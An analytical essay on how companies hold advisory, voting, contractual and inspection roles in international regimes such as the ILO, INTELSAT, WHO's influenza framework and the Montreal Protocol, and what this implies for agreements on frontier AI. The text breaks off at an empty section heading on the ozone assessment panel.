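# Industry seats in international regimes and what they imply for agreements on frontier AI

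## What an industry seat is and how to judge its effect

An industry seat is a standing role that a company or trade body holds in making, applying or checking the rules of an international regime. A regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures through which states govern one subject together. Its parties, the members bound by the agreement, are almost always states, but firms advise on treaties, keep records for them, write technical standards under them and, in some fields, carry out the inspections. Researchers disagree about whether this work strengthens or weakens a regime.

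Most of the useful evidence comes from four regimes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and engineers from companies that made or used those chemicals sit on its advisory committees. The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, certifies rough diamonds to keep stones that fund rebel armies off the market, and it relies on traders' own paperwork. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets air travel standards that airlines and aircraft makers help draft. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), its counterpart for shipping, sets safety and pollution rules, and private bodies called classification societies often check compliance on governments' behalf.

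Artificial intelligence raises the same problem, and proposed agreements tend to target either compute or frontier models. Compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips do. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and its developer is the company that trains it.

### The kinds of seat

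| Seat | What the holder does | Hold over the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting member | Votes on the text of a rule | Can help to pass or defeat it | Employers' delegates at the International Labour Organization |
| Contract signatory | Takes on legal duties of its own by contract | Can bargain over terms or refuse to sign | Vaccine makers with supply contracts at the World Health Organization |
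| Observer | Attends, usually speaks and submits papers, does not vote | Persuasion | The airlines' trade association at ICAO |
| Member of a national delegation | Sits with a state's officials and may speak for the state | Whatever that state has, its vote included | Shipping industry staff at the IMO |
| Technical expert | Assesses what is feasible, when and at what cost | Shapes the facts on which parties decide | Company engineers on the ozone committees |
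| Record-keeper | Logs who made, held or sold an item | Controls much of the evidence of compliance | Diamond traders |
| Inspector acting for a state | Examines and certifies under a government's authority | Decides in practice who passes | Classification societies |

The table does not rank seats by influence. A voting member can be outvoted, while an expert whose committee reports that no substitute exists may settle the matter before anyone votes. A record-keeper can make a strict rule ineffective by keeping bad records. One company can also hold several seats at once, for example by lending an engineer to an expert panel while its trade body attends as an observer.

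The rules for observer access can admit groups that represent business. Durkee (2017) explains in *Industry Lobbying and Interest Blind Access Norms at International Organizations* that a group seeking consultative status at the United Nations must be a nonprofit, draw its funding from its members, support the organisation's work and show that it has internal governance. A trade association of oil companies can meet all these conditions. Durkee calls such rules "interest blind" because they ignore whether a group speaks for profit-making members. *Introduction to Symposium on Industry Associations in Transnational Legal Ordering* traces the approach to the League of Nations, which did not distinguish between commercial and public-interest associations. The World Health Organization moved away from this approach in 2016 with a framework that classes international business associations as private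 sector entities, alongside companies and separate from other nonprofit groups.

Durkee writes that removing for-profit groups is "neither possible nor prudent", and that a workable reform would start by accepting that every group admitted will push a special interest, then regulate accordingly. Durkee (2023), in *Industry groups in international governance*, develops this into a framework for access rules, meant to keep the benefits of business engagement while limiting the harm, and notes that scholars have given the rules themselves little attention. The approach seems sensible for observers. It is less clear how much it can do about the other seats, since an access rule screens only those who apply in their own name, and not, for example, a shipping executive who attends as part of a government's delegation.

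### Why governments admit firms

The most obvious reason to give industry a seat is that companies have knowledge governments lack. A chemical company knows whether its new refrigerant corrodes a compressor, and a ministry usually doesn't. A second reason is money. Inspecting every ship or logging every parcel of diamonds takes staff that many governments cannot afford, and Durkee (2023) finds that international organisations turn to business partners partly for funding. A third is that companies control the assets being regulated. If a handful of companies own the factories, aircraft or data centres, a rule takes effect only when those companies change what they do.

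Chesterman (2025) argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the most important divide in AI governance may be between public and private power rather than between the United States and China. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In 2021, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent that much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Researchers have followed the funding, with around 70% of new AI PhDs going into industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. A government that wants an independent expert therefore has fewer to choose from.

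Firms that helped to write a rule may also accept it more readily. IISD's *Three key principles for fairer and more effective private sector involvement* credits a consensus process that included business for the broad recognition of United Nations principles on agricultural investment. It also calls for safeguards to keep private influence proportionate.

The same facts also make industry seats dangerous, because the company with the best information has a stake in the answer, and the company that controls the assets can make a rule fail by acting slowly. Durkee's *Privatizing International Governance* cites complaints that the pharmaceutical industry has had outsized influence on international health standards, sometimes against public health aims, and similar fears about banking. These are accusations, and it is hard to say what would prove one.

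### Capture

Capture is the usual name for the danger. Here it means a lasting shift of rules or enforcement away from the public purpose and towards the regulated industry, which that industry itself has caused. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, who argued in 1971 that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. (Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".)

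Stigler listed four favours that an industry seeks from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hinder substitute products or support complementary ones, and price-fixing. He expected firms to prefer entry control to cash, because every newcomer would claim a share of the cash. He gave the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines and had not allowed any new trunk carrier to start since its creation in 1938. He also ran a statistical test on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. Limits were looser where long rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railways, where farms had many trucks, and where highways were better.

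That pattern fits Stigler's theory, but it doesn't show what the railways did in each state legislature. Stigler was willing to infer a policy's purpose from who gained by it. Any regulation redistributes money, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think a generation of scholars copied Stigler's approach and so found capture almost everywhere.

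Their own definition requires that regulation repeatedly turns from the public interest towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To make the charge stick, an accuser has to do three things:

- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry meant to bring this about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

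Evidence that an industry wanted to influence a regulator, or benefited from its decisions, doesn't show that the industry caused those decisions. Carpenter and Moss discuss Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who in 1892 assured a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to see things the railways' way. Olney's letter is a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss find the evidence of industry's causal role incomplete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest thing in American history to a fully demonstrated case of capture.

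This standard is hard to meet, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it may miss real cases. In an international regime, the public interest is easier to define because the treaty states a purpose, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, although industry may have helped word that purpose. Intent is harder to trace because a company can work through several governments at once, often in private.

The same book also distinguishes strong from weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, or at least in need of a wholly new policy and agency, while weak capture removes only some of the benefit of regulation. A regime that industry has weakened may therefore still be worth keeping, especially where the realistic alternative is no agreement. Carpenter and Moss also describe corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened, whereas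 Stigler worried mostly about incumbents using strict rules to keep rivals out. An agreement on frontier models could suffer from either, for example through safety tests that everyone passes, or through tests so expensive that only the largest developers can pay for them.

### Compliance and depth

Defenders of industry seats often point to compliance, meaning behaviour that matches the rule. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may comply because agreements ask for little that they would not have done anyway, which makes compliance weaker evidence than it looks. Their article, "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?", responded to research that, according to Knowt's study notes on the article, reported generally high compliance with international agreements and very little enforcement.

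Compliance rates don't measure depth, which is how far a rule requires firms to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country's factories would make 80 tonnes of a harmful chemical next year if no treaty existed. A treaty that caps output at 100 tonnes would get perfect compliance and change nothing. A cap of 30 tonnes would have a depth of 50 tonnes. If the factories then made 40 tonnes, the country would be in breach even though it had cut its output in half. Ranking the two treaties by compliance would put the 100-tonne cap first, although only the 30-tonne cap reduced output.

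Downs and colleagues also argued that deeper agreements need stronger penalties, because a party can gain more by cheating on them while others comply. Shallow agreements that worked without penalties are therefore poor evidence that a deep one could.

Companies with industry seats can raise compliance by helping to carry out a hard rule or by persuading the parties to adopt an easy one, and the compliance figures look the same in both cases. To distinguish the two, evaluators have to estimate what firms would have done without the rule. That estimate is always contestable, and the firms hold much of the data needed to make it.

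### What a biased adviser can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides a theory of the technical expert's seat. It models an informed adviser whose goals differ slightly from the decision-maker's. It shows that such an adviser will, in effect, report only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the number of ranges depends on how far their goals differ.

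In a simple model, a government must set a phase-out date within the next ten years, a period that runs from 0 to 1. The right date, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere in that period, and only the company knows it. The government's loss is the square of the gap between the date it picks and θ. The company's loss is the square of the gap between that date and θ + b, where b is its bias, meaning how much later than θ it always wants the date to be. Both sides know b. Nobody can check the company's report, and a false report carries no penalty, so economists call this cheap talk.

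It might seem that the government could simply subtract b from whatever the company reports. But the company would foresee this and add more, and no exact report could survive that. Rough reports can. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the derivation in a few lines. When the government hears a range, its best choice is the midpoint. Consider a company whose true date falls exactly on the line t between two ranges with midpoints q and q′. It must have no preference between the two reports, or companies just to one side of the line would switch. Its ideal date, t + b, therefore lies halfway between q and q′. Working this through makes each range longer than the one before it by 4b. With N ranges that together cover a length of 1, the shortest has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1), and that number has to be positive. So the adviser can send at most the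 largest number of messages N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

| Bias b | On a ten-year scale | Most messages | Dividing lines (years) | Typical error of the date set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 10 weeks | 5 | 0.4, 1.6, 3.6, 6.4 | 10 months |
| 0.1 | 1 year | 2 | 3 | 21 months |
| 0.25 | 2.5 years | 1 | none | 35 months |

With a bias of b = 0.02, the company can use up to five messages, because 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.02 = 0.8 is below 1, while six messages give 1.2. With b = 0.1, the limit is two messages, which give 0.4, while three give 1.2. With b = 0.25, even two messages give exactly 1, which is not below 1, so the company is left with a single message. That is the same as silence, so the government learns nothing and picks year five. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of honesty in language models, lists the limits for other biases as seven messages at 0.01, four at 0.04 and three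 at 0.08. Most of the precision is lost while the disagreement is still small. (The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

These counts are upper limits. *Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017) stresses that there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser's messages carry no information and the decision-maker ignores them.

The ranges also differ in width. At b = 0.02, the earliest covers about five months and the latest more than three and a half years. A committee chair could therefore get more precise information from a company that wants delay when it reports that a change can come soon than when it reports that the change will take long.

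By the same arithmetic, if the government let the company set the date, it would be late by exactly b. That is one year when b is 0.1, less than the 21-month typical error from listening to advice. Even at b = 0.25, the company's own date would be closer on average. Jain and Roy note that a cap on the expert's discretion works well when the conflict is small. Here, that means letting the company choose any date up to a deadline. This gives some support for giving firms real tasks within fixed limits. But the company's errors are all towards delay, and in the model a year too late is no worse than a year too early. That assumption is hard to accept for a chemical that lingers in the atmosphere or a dangerous AI model.

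A second adviser can help, depending on what that adviser wants. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) model two fully informed experts who speak publicly, one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker does no better than by consulting the less biased one alone. In one of their examples, the biases are 1/40 and 1/9, and the decision-maker learns only which of four ranges the truth lies in, the last covering about two-thirds of the scale. The less biased expert alone could also support four ranges, with the widest covering only two-fifths. Consulting ten companies from one industry may therefore add very little to consulting the least biased of them.

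Two experts who lean in opposite directions always help, unless both are extremists, in which case neither reveals anything. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may bring out the whole truth. On a refrigerants committee, the useful opponent might be a firm that sells the substitute. The result depends on the set-up, though. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, the decision-maker delegates and prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones.

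Real committees differ from all these models. Their members meet for years and have reputations to lose, and outsiders can test some of what they report. The models fit best when members make claims that are hard to check, such as a company's estimate of its own costs.

### Questions to put to each case

Judging whether a seat led firms to act sooner than they otherwise would have requires a comparison, perhaps with similar firms that had no seat, or with the same firms before they got one. If a company joined its first committee after announcing that it would stop making a product, the seat did not cause that decision.

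A rule's depth is the gap between what it required and the best forecast of what firms would have done without it, minus however much exemptions weakened the requirement. An exemption lets a firm keep doing what the rule otherwise forbids, so a strict rule with generous exemptions can be quite shallow.

Companies can block an agreement visibly by voting against it. They can also decline to sign, persuade one friendly government to refuse consent where the body decides by consensus, or withhold data that nobody else has. Much then depends on verification, the checks by which parties learn whether others keep an agreement, and on whether anyone outside the industry can carry out those checks.

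The result may have other causes, such as demand for the product that was already falling or a national law that forced the change before the international rule did. The seat's effect is hardest to judge when a company profits from the rule itself. A firm that holds the patent on a substitute has a strong reason to support a ban on the older product and to comply early, which is the kind of motive Stigler described. But if the ban also serves the treaty's purpose, it does not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, and the early compliance may be due more to the patent than to the seat.

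## Firms that vote, sign or contract: labour, satellites and influenza vaccines

In most international regimes, companies can talk to the parties but cannot vote, and they sign nothing binding. A few organisations have given them a more formal role. The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives employers a vote on its standards. The satellite organisation INTELSAT had private companies among its signatories, and the World Health Organization (WHO) signs contracts with vaccine makers under its influenza rules.

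### Employers' votes at the International Labour Organization

States founded the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919 to improve working conditions, and it now has 187 member states. Under its constitution, each state sends four delegates to the yearly conference that adopts labour standards: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes individually, so an employers' delegate may vote against their own government. Governments nominate the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the country's main business and union bodies. No company votes in its own name, and an employers' delegate has to represent small shops as well as multinationals.

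Conventions are standards that bind states once they ratify them, and the conference adopts them by two-thirds of the votes cast. If every state sent a full delegation and everyone voted, there would be 748 votes, 187 of them from employers. Defeating a convention would take 250 votes, so the employers would need 63 more, or the support of both delegates from about 32 governments.

Employers cannot vote a text down alone, but they can help defeat one by abstaining. In 2005 most employers' delegates abstained on a convention about work on fishing vessels, and the text failed because the vote fell short of the quorum. Two years later the conference adopted a revised version almost unopposed.

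This arrangement probably produces standards that are milder and easier to carry out than those governments and unions would write by themselves, though there is little direct evidence for either effect. A convention has little effect on a company until the company's government ratifies it and passes the necessary laws. Employers can lobby at that stage too, so outvoting them at the conference may gain workers very little.

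### The dispute over the right to strike

The employers used their position most effectively long after the vote on Convention 87, which was adopted in 1948. The convention protects freedom of association and is one of ten that the ILO treats as fundamental. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* points out that 157 states have ratified it and that the word "strike" does not appear in it.

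Two committees check how states apply conventions. The Committee of Experts, 20 specialists who serve as individuals, reads governments' reports and comments on them. The Committee on Standards, made up of government, employer and worker representatives, then picks some of those cases to discuss. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes how the two came into conflict over strikes. The experts first suggested in 1959 that banning strikes might breach the convention, and by 1992 they had concluded that it covered strikes. Employers' representatives began to contest this view in 1989. They also denied that the experts had any authority to interpret the convention.

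In 2012 the employers' and workers' groups could not agree on which cases the Committee on Standards should examine, because the employers refused to discuss any that involved a right to strike. The committee examined no cases of non-compliance that year, including those unrelated to strikes. The employers could block this work without winning a vote because the committee needed a list that both groups accepted. The committee later resumed work but has omitted the right to strike from its conclusions on Convention 87 ever since.

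In 2013 the employers argued that under the ILO's constitution only the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, could interpret conventions. Ten years later the chair of the workers' group asked for a ruling from the Court. The request included a second question, on the experts' authority, but the resolution's drafters removed it before the vote. The ILO's executive, the Governing Body, sent the remaining question to the Court in November 2023. It has 28 government members, 14 employer members and 14 worker members. One participant in the case then urged the Court not to answer, arguing that employers and workers had not both consented and that a ruling would endanger their dialogue.

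The Court answered anyway, holding on 21 May 2026 by ten votes to four that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. It reasoned mainly that the convention lets workers' organisations organise their "activities", and that a strike is an activity in the ordinary sense of the word. Some participants had wanted the Court to give special weight to the records of the 1940s negotiations because employers, workers and governments had all taken part. The Court refused, and found those records inconclusive in any case. It gave more weight to what the ILO's supervisory bodies had said since. Employers' votes on a text therefore give them no special say in how it is later interpreted.

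The Court did not decide what the right to strike includes or what conditions a state may put on it, and Dawn's *UN court rules right to strike protected in ILO treaty* (2026) notes that the opinion is not binding. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point, though probably not the end of the discussion.

The employers deliberately weakened enforcement on one subject for 14 years. This may not amount to capture, because Carpenter and Moss's test also requires a move away from the public interest, and the meaning of the convention was in real doubt. Several states shared the employers' reading, and four of the fourteen judges voted against the Court's answer. The case is better evidence of how much an industry group can delay once a committee depends on its consent. It also shows the value of giving the other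 side a seat, since the workers' group had the standing to ask for a referral. Without an organised opponent, the employers' silence on strikes might have lasted indefinitely.

### INTELSAT and its private signatory

INTELSAT, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. It was founded in 1964 under two agreements. Governments signed the first, which set out the principles and structure. The second covered finance and operations, and a government could either sign it or name a telecommunications body to sign instead. In much of Europe that body was the state telephone administration. The United States named COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier.

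The fullest recent account for readers interested in AI is *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. As they describe it, the US government wanted a quick win in the space race and a network that reached developing countries, but expected that the telephone company AT&T, if left alone, would build a private monopoly serving only rich ones. COMSAT was a compromise, with half its shares going to telephone and telegraph carriers and half to the public. Six of its fifteen directors represented the carriers, six represented the public, and the President appointed three. Its share sale raised $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money.

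Members put in capital and received returns on it, along with satellite service and free access to the technical data. Votes were based on investment, and investment on expected use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance calls within the United States, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share further.

Forethought puts the United States' opening share of the votes at 60.1%, but its other figures fit 61% better. The agreements reserved up to 17% of the votes for new members, to be taken proportionally from the founders, and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. Cutting a 61% share by 17% leaves about 50.6%, which meets that guarantee, while the same cut to 60.1% leaves 49.9%, which is not even a majority.

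COMSAT cast those votes. It also managed the system, so it prepared the plans and contracts that the members voted on. It had ordered the first satellite before INTELSAT existed. The 1962 act allowed the President to supervise COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments, so its votes reflected American policy as well as its shareholders' interests. The other members would have had trouble telling the two apart.

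The founders limited the power of the American member, COMSAT, which held a majority of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed COMSAT's votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia held 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches. If Canada, Japan and Australia all sided with COMSAT, the Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not stop them. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously, perhaps because they were content or because they saw no point in opposing a majority holder.

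The Europeans had accepted these terms because the 1964 agreements were temporary. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, and the United States had promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and gradually transferred management from COMSAT to INTELSAT itself, finishing in 1979. COMSAT remained the American signatory, and its share kept falling as other countries' traffic grew.

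Measured by coverage, INTELSAT worked very well. It reached every inhabited region by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. But its members were also its customers and investors, so hardly anyone had to act against their own interest, and the agreement was shallow in most respects. The temporary agreements did impose one real constraint, a ban on separate regional systems. This protected the members from competition, much as Stigler's airlines were protected from new entrants. The permanent agreements only required a procedure before anyone set up such a system.

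That protection did not last. Regional satellite systems took business from INTELSAT in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took most of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. Competition forced it to lower its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to lower them in poor countries too. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to subsidise goodwill. The members privatised INTELSAT in 2001.

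### Copying INTELSAT for advanced AI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose INTELSAT as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. They argue that if governments want such a project, INTELSAT deserves as much attention as the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. They do not argue that the project is desirable.

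Their best argument is that an AI project modelled on the satellite organisation would be politically feasible. The United States could have built a satellite network alone but chose to work with partners, because it kept control of the early decisions while its allies got technology and some influence. Negotiators set up the organisation in two years by starting with a small group and leaving the hardest questions for later. An AI project could also start with a few members, postpone the hardest questions and admit more members later.

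In a later Forethought essay, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill develops this into a detailed plan, though he says he is not confident in every part of it. He wants the project to hold a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in fact, and to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project.

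The two authors list several differences between satellites and AGI. The military uses of AGI matter more, which makes sharing harder. The United States also depends on its allies for AI more than it did for satellites, because it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. They think this makes an agreement more attractive but possibly slower to negotiate. Ownership is the difference that matters most for industry seats. In the 1960s the US government controlled every American launch rocket and had paid for much of the early research, so it could create COMSAT and decide who sat on its board. Private companies now lead AI development and own almost all the specialised chips. A government that wanted a COMSAT for AI would have to buy out existing developers, compel them to take part, or offer them good enough terms to join. Developers who joined voluntarily would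 probably ask for shares and a hand in management, which would recreate the double role that INTELSAT spent the 1970s undoing.

Voting by investment is also a poor fit for safety decisions. INTELSAT's members voted on budgets and launches, and the largest investors generally had the most to lose from a bad decision. If the members of an AI project had to decide whether to delay a model that might be dangerous, the largest investors would bear most of the cost of the delay, while the harm from going ahead could fall on countries with no votes. Weighted voting would then give the most say to those with the strongest reason to continue. Safety decisions could require a separate majority, counted by state, but that would be an addition to the INTELSAT model that its history doesn't support.

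A competing AGI project could defeat the whole purpose of the monopoly MacAskill proposes, whereas a competing satellite network cost INTELSAT money, and INTELSAT survived for decades with competitors. INTELSAT held its near-monopoly for over a decade, which may be long enough if AGI arrives soon. But it kept that position partly because the Soviet Union was behind in the technology and had little need for an international network. INTELSAT succeeded in getting a technology into use quickly, and never had to persuade its members to hold back.

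### Contracts with influenza vaccine makers

WHO's contracts with vaccine makers began with a dispute over virus samples. National laboratories send influenza viruses to a network that WHO coordinates, and manufacturers use them to develop vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which gives manufacturers access to viruses in exchange for a share of their products.

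Companies' duties under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework come from contracts that each of them signs with WHO. The framework is not a treaty, and companies are not parties to it. A vaccine or antiviral maker that wants virus material from WHO's network of influenza laboratories has to choose at least two of six commitments. It can, for example, donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it produces it, reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Separately, the companies that use the network together pay half its running costs. The framework's members set that half at about $28 million a year.

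The companies have been paying the money for years. Their promise to supply vaccine is worth far more but is untested, because the last influenza pandemic was in 2009. If a company failed to deliver, WHO could take it to binding arbitration, but both sides would first have to agree on the conditions. During a pandemic, that might well take too long, particularly if the company's own government wanted the doses.

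WHO's leverage over the companies also depends on their needing its samples. The contracts cover physical virus material, but a manufacturer can now start work on some vaccines from a published genetic sequence. Love (2026) raises this objection to the whole approach in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group on access to medicines. Love adds that companies can get pathogens from other sources, and that proving which sample or sequence a company used may be impractical. Love would have governments impose the duty to share when they authorise or buy a product, a step manufacturers cannot avoid. Love seems right about leverage, but this proposal would leave enforcement to the governments that buy first, which are often the ones that poorer countries worry about.

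States are now negotiating a similar system for other diseases. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing for later, and the agreement cannot take effect without it. The agreement sets a target of 20% of a participating manufacturer's pandemic production, with at least half of it donated. The Assembly had expected to adopt the annex in May 2026. Instead, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), the Assembly gave negotiators another year and a mandate that expressly covers legally binding contracts between manufacturers and WHO.

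The form of those contracts is still in dispute. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that almost every regional group that spoke at the September 2026 talks wanted standard contracts, while the European Union opposed them as too "transactional". Buder describes a narrower disagreement, since both the African and the European proposals include binding contracts. Many developing countries want the annex to contain the full text of the contracts. The alternative is for the annex to set minimum terms and for WHO to bargain with each manufacturer. Under a standard contract, a company must sign or go without, whereas individual bargaining lets a company with a vaccine that everyone needs hold out for better terms.

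The September round ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a draft that left open whether the annex would exclude influenza. If it did, the 2011 contracts would presumably continue alongside it. After the November round, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) restated the aim of finishing by May 2027. At the end of 2026 there is still no annex, so manufacturers have no new contracts to sign.

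### Who can block, who pays and what follows a breach

| | ILO | INTELSAT | WHO influenza framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What industry holds | Votes, but no duties under the conventions | Votes and financial duties | Duties by contract, but no vote |
| Who can block | Employers with about a sixth of government votes, or employers alone where a committee needs their agreement | COMSAT alone until 1973; other members only together | Any one company can refuse to sign, for itself |
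| Who pays | Governments | Signatories, by investment share | Companies, in money and products |
| What follows a breach | A complaint against the government | Suspension of a signatory that does not pay | Arbitration between WHO and the company |

The ILO separates power from responsibility most sharply. Employers help to write its conventions, but if a company ignores one, any complaint is against the state. Unions, employers' bodies or other states can bring a complaint, and in the gravest cases the Governing Body can appoint a commission of inquiry and ask the conference to act on its findings. The company answers only to national law. INTELSAT's signatories, by contrast, risked losing their own capital and votes.

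The influenza contracts place duties directly on companies, with more legal force than AI companies' voluntary commitments. But a company accepts such duties only in exchange for something it cannot easily get elsewhere. INTELSAT became much less valuable to its members once cables could also carry telephone calls, and WHO's virus collection may become less valuable to companies if they can use genetic sequences instead. Governments that want AI developers to sign a future agreement will need to offer or withhold something the developers cannot replace.

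## Firms as technical advisers: the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, controls chemicals that destroy this ozone. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. Under the original terms, developed countries were to halve their use of CFCs over about ten years. By 1992 the parties had changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996.

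Falkner (2005) notes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that writers often cite the protocol as one of the clearest examples of business influence on an environmental treaty. Much of that influence came from decisions that chemical companies made internally, before their engineers joined the treaty's committees.

### DuPont's change of position

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The American company DuPont was the largest CFC maker, with more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont helped pay for research into the theory, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. Consumers didn't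 wait for the results, and large brands dropped CFC aerosols in 1975. Federal agencies then moved against most of the rest, and US manufacturers lost about a fifth of the world market.

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend the limits to other uses, DuPont and other producers and users founded the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the proposal. Conditions favored the Alliance at first, because public interest had faded, the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes after spending about $70 million on it.

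British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began a review of the evidence and found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. That September the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy came out in favour of international limits, and DuPont followed. DuPont wanted a cap at existing levels and a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted a phase-out within ten years.

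DuPont backed the protocol in 1987 but resisted going further. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts, according to Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont*. On 15 March a scientific panel convened by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced on 24 March that it would stop making CFCs.

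Multinational Monitor (1990) called the promise mostly a public relations ploy, because DuPont had set no timetable and had made the halt depend on finding alternatives. DuPont later gave 2000 as its goal. Hoechst, the largest German producer, committed in April 1989 to stopping by 1995 and stopped in 1994, before any other chemical company. Still, DuPont's announcement split the industry, so governments no longer faced a united claim that a phase-out was impossible.

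### Why DuPont changed

The timing of DuPont's decisions fits its claim that it followed the science, but it would also fit a company worried only about regulation, because new evidence changed what governments were likely to do. DuPont's managers expected strict US regulation in 1986 and a faster timetable in 1988. Falkner adds that the March 1988 findings were not conclusive and contained no policy prescriptions. Most companies that used CFCs kept arguing that the 1987 limits were enough.

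Expected profit explains more about the kind of rule DuPont wanted. The two most common CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to cost five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager: "You make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle." DuPont had identified several possible substitutes by 1980, but customers would not pay for them while CFCs remained cheap, so only a government limit could create the market. DuPont also needed the limit to be international, because the American aerosol ban had hurt it while European rivals kept selling. Its support for the protocol depended on assurances that those rivals would gain no advantage.

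Profit alone can't explain the timing of DuPont's change of position, since the substitutes were no less promising in 1980, when the company was organising against regulation. The returns were also uncertain. Congress later taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and many customers replaced CFCs without buying the chemical industry's alternatives. DuPont could afford the risk because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

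Fear of lawsuits is a more plausible motive for DuPont than expiring patents, which some observers have cited. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998) dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s. DuPont had promised to stop if its product proved harmful, so carrying on after March 1988 would have looked bad in court. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not list liability among the company's reasons, but the officials might not have volunteered it.

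The most convincing account combines the first two motives. The ozone hole made regulation likely, and DuPont expected to do better than its competitors under an international rule. Neither motive required a seat on the treaty's technical committees, which did not exist until late 1988. However, McFarland was the only industry member of the scientific panel that reported in March 1988. His presence may have helped DuPont's managers trust the findings so quickly.

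### How the assessment panel works

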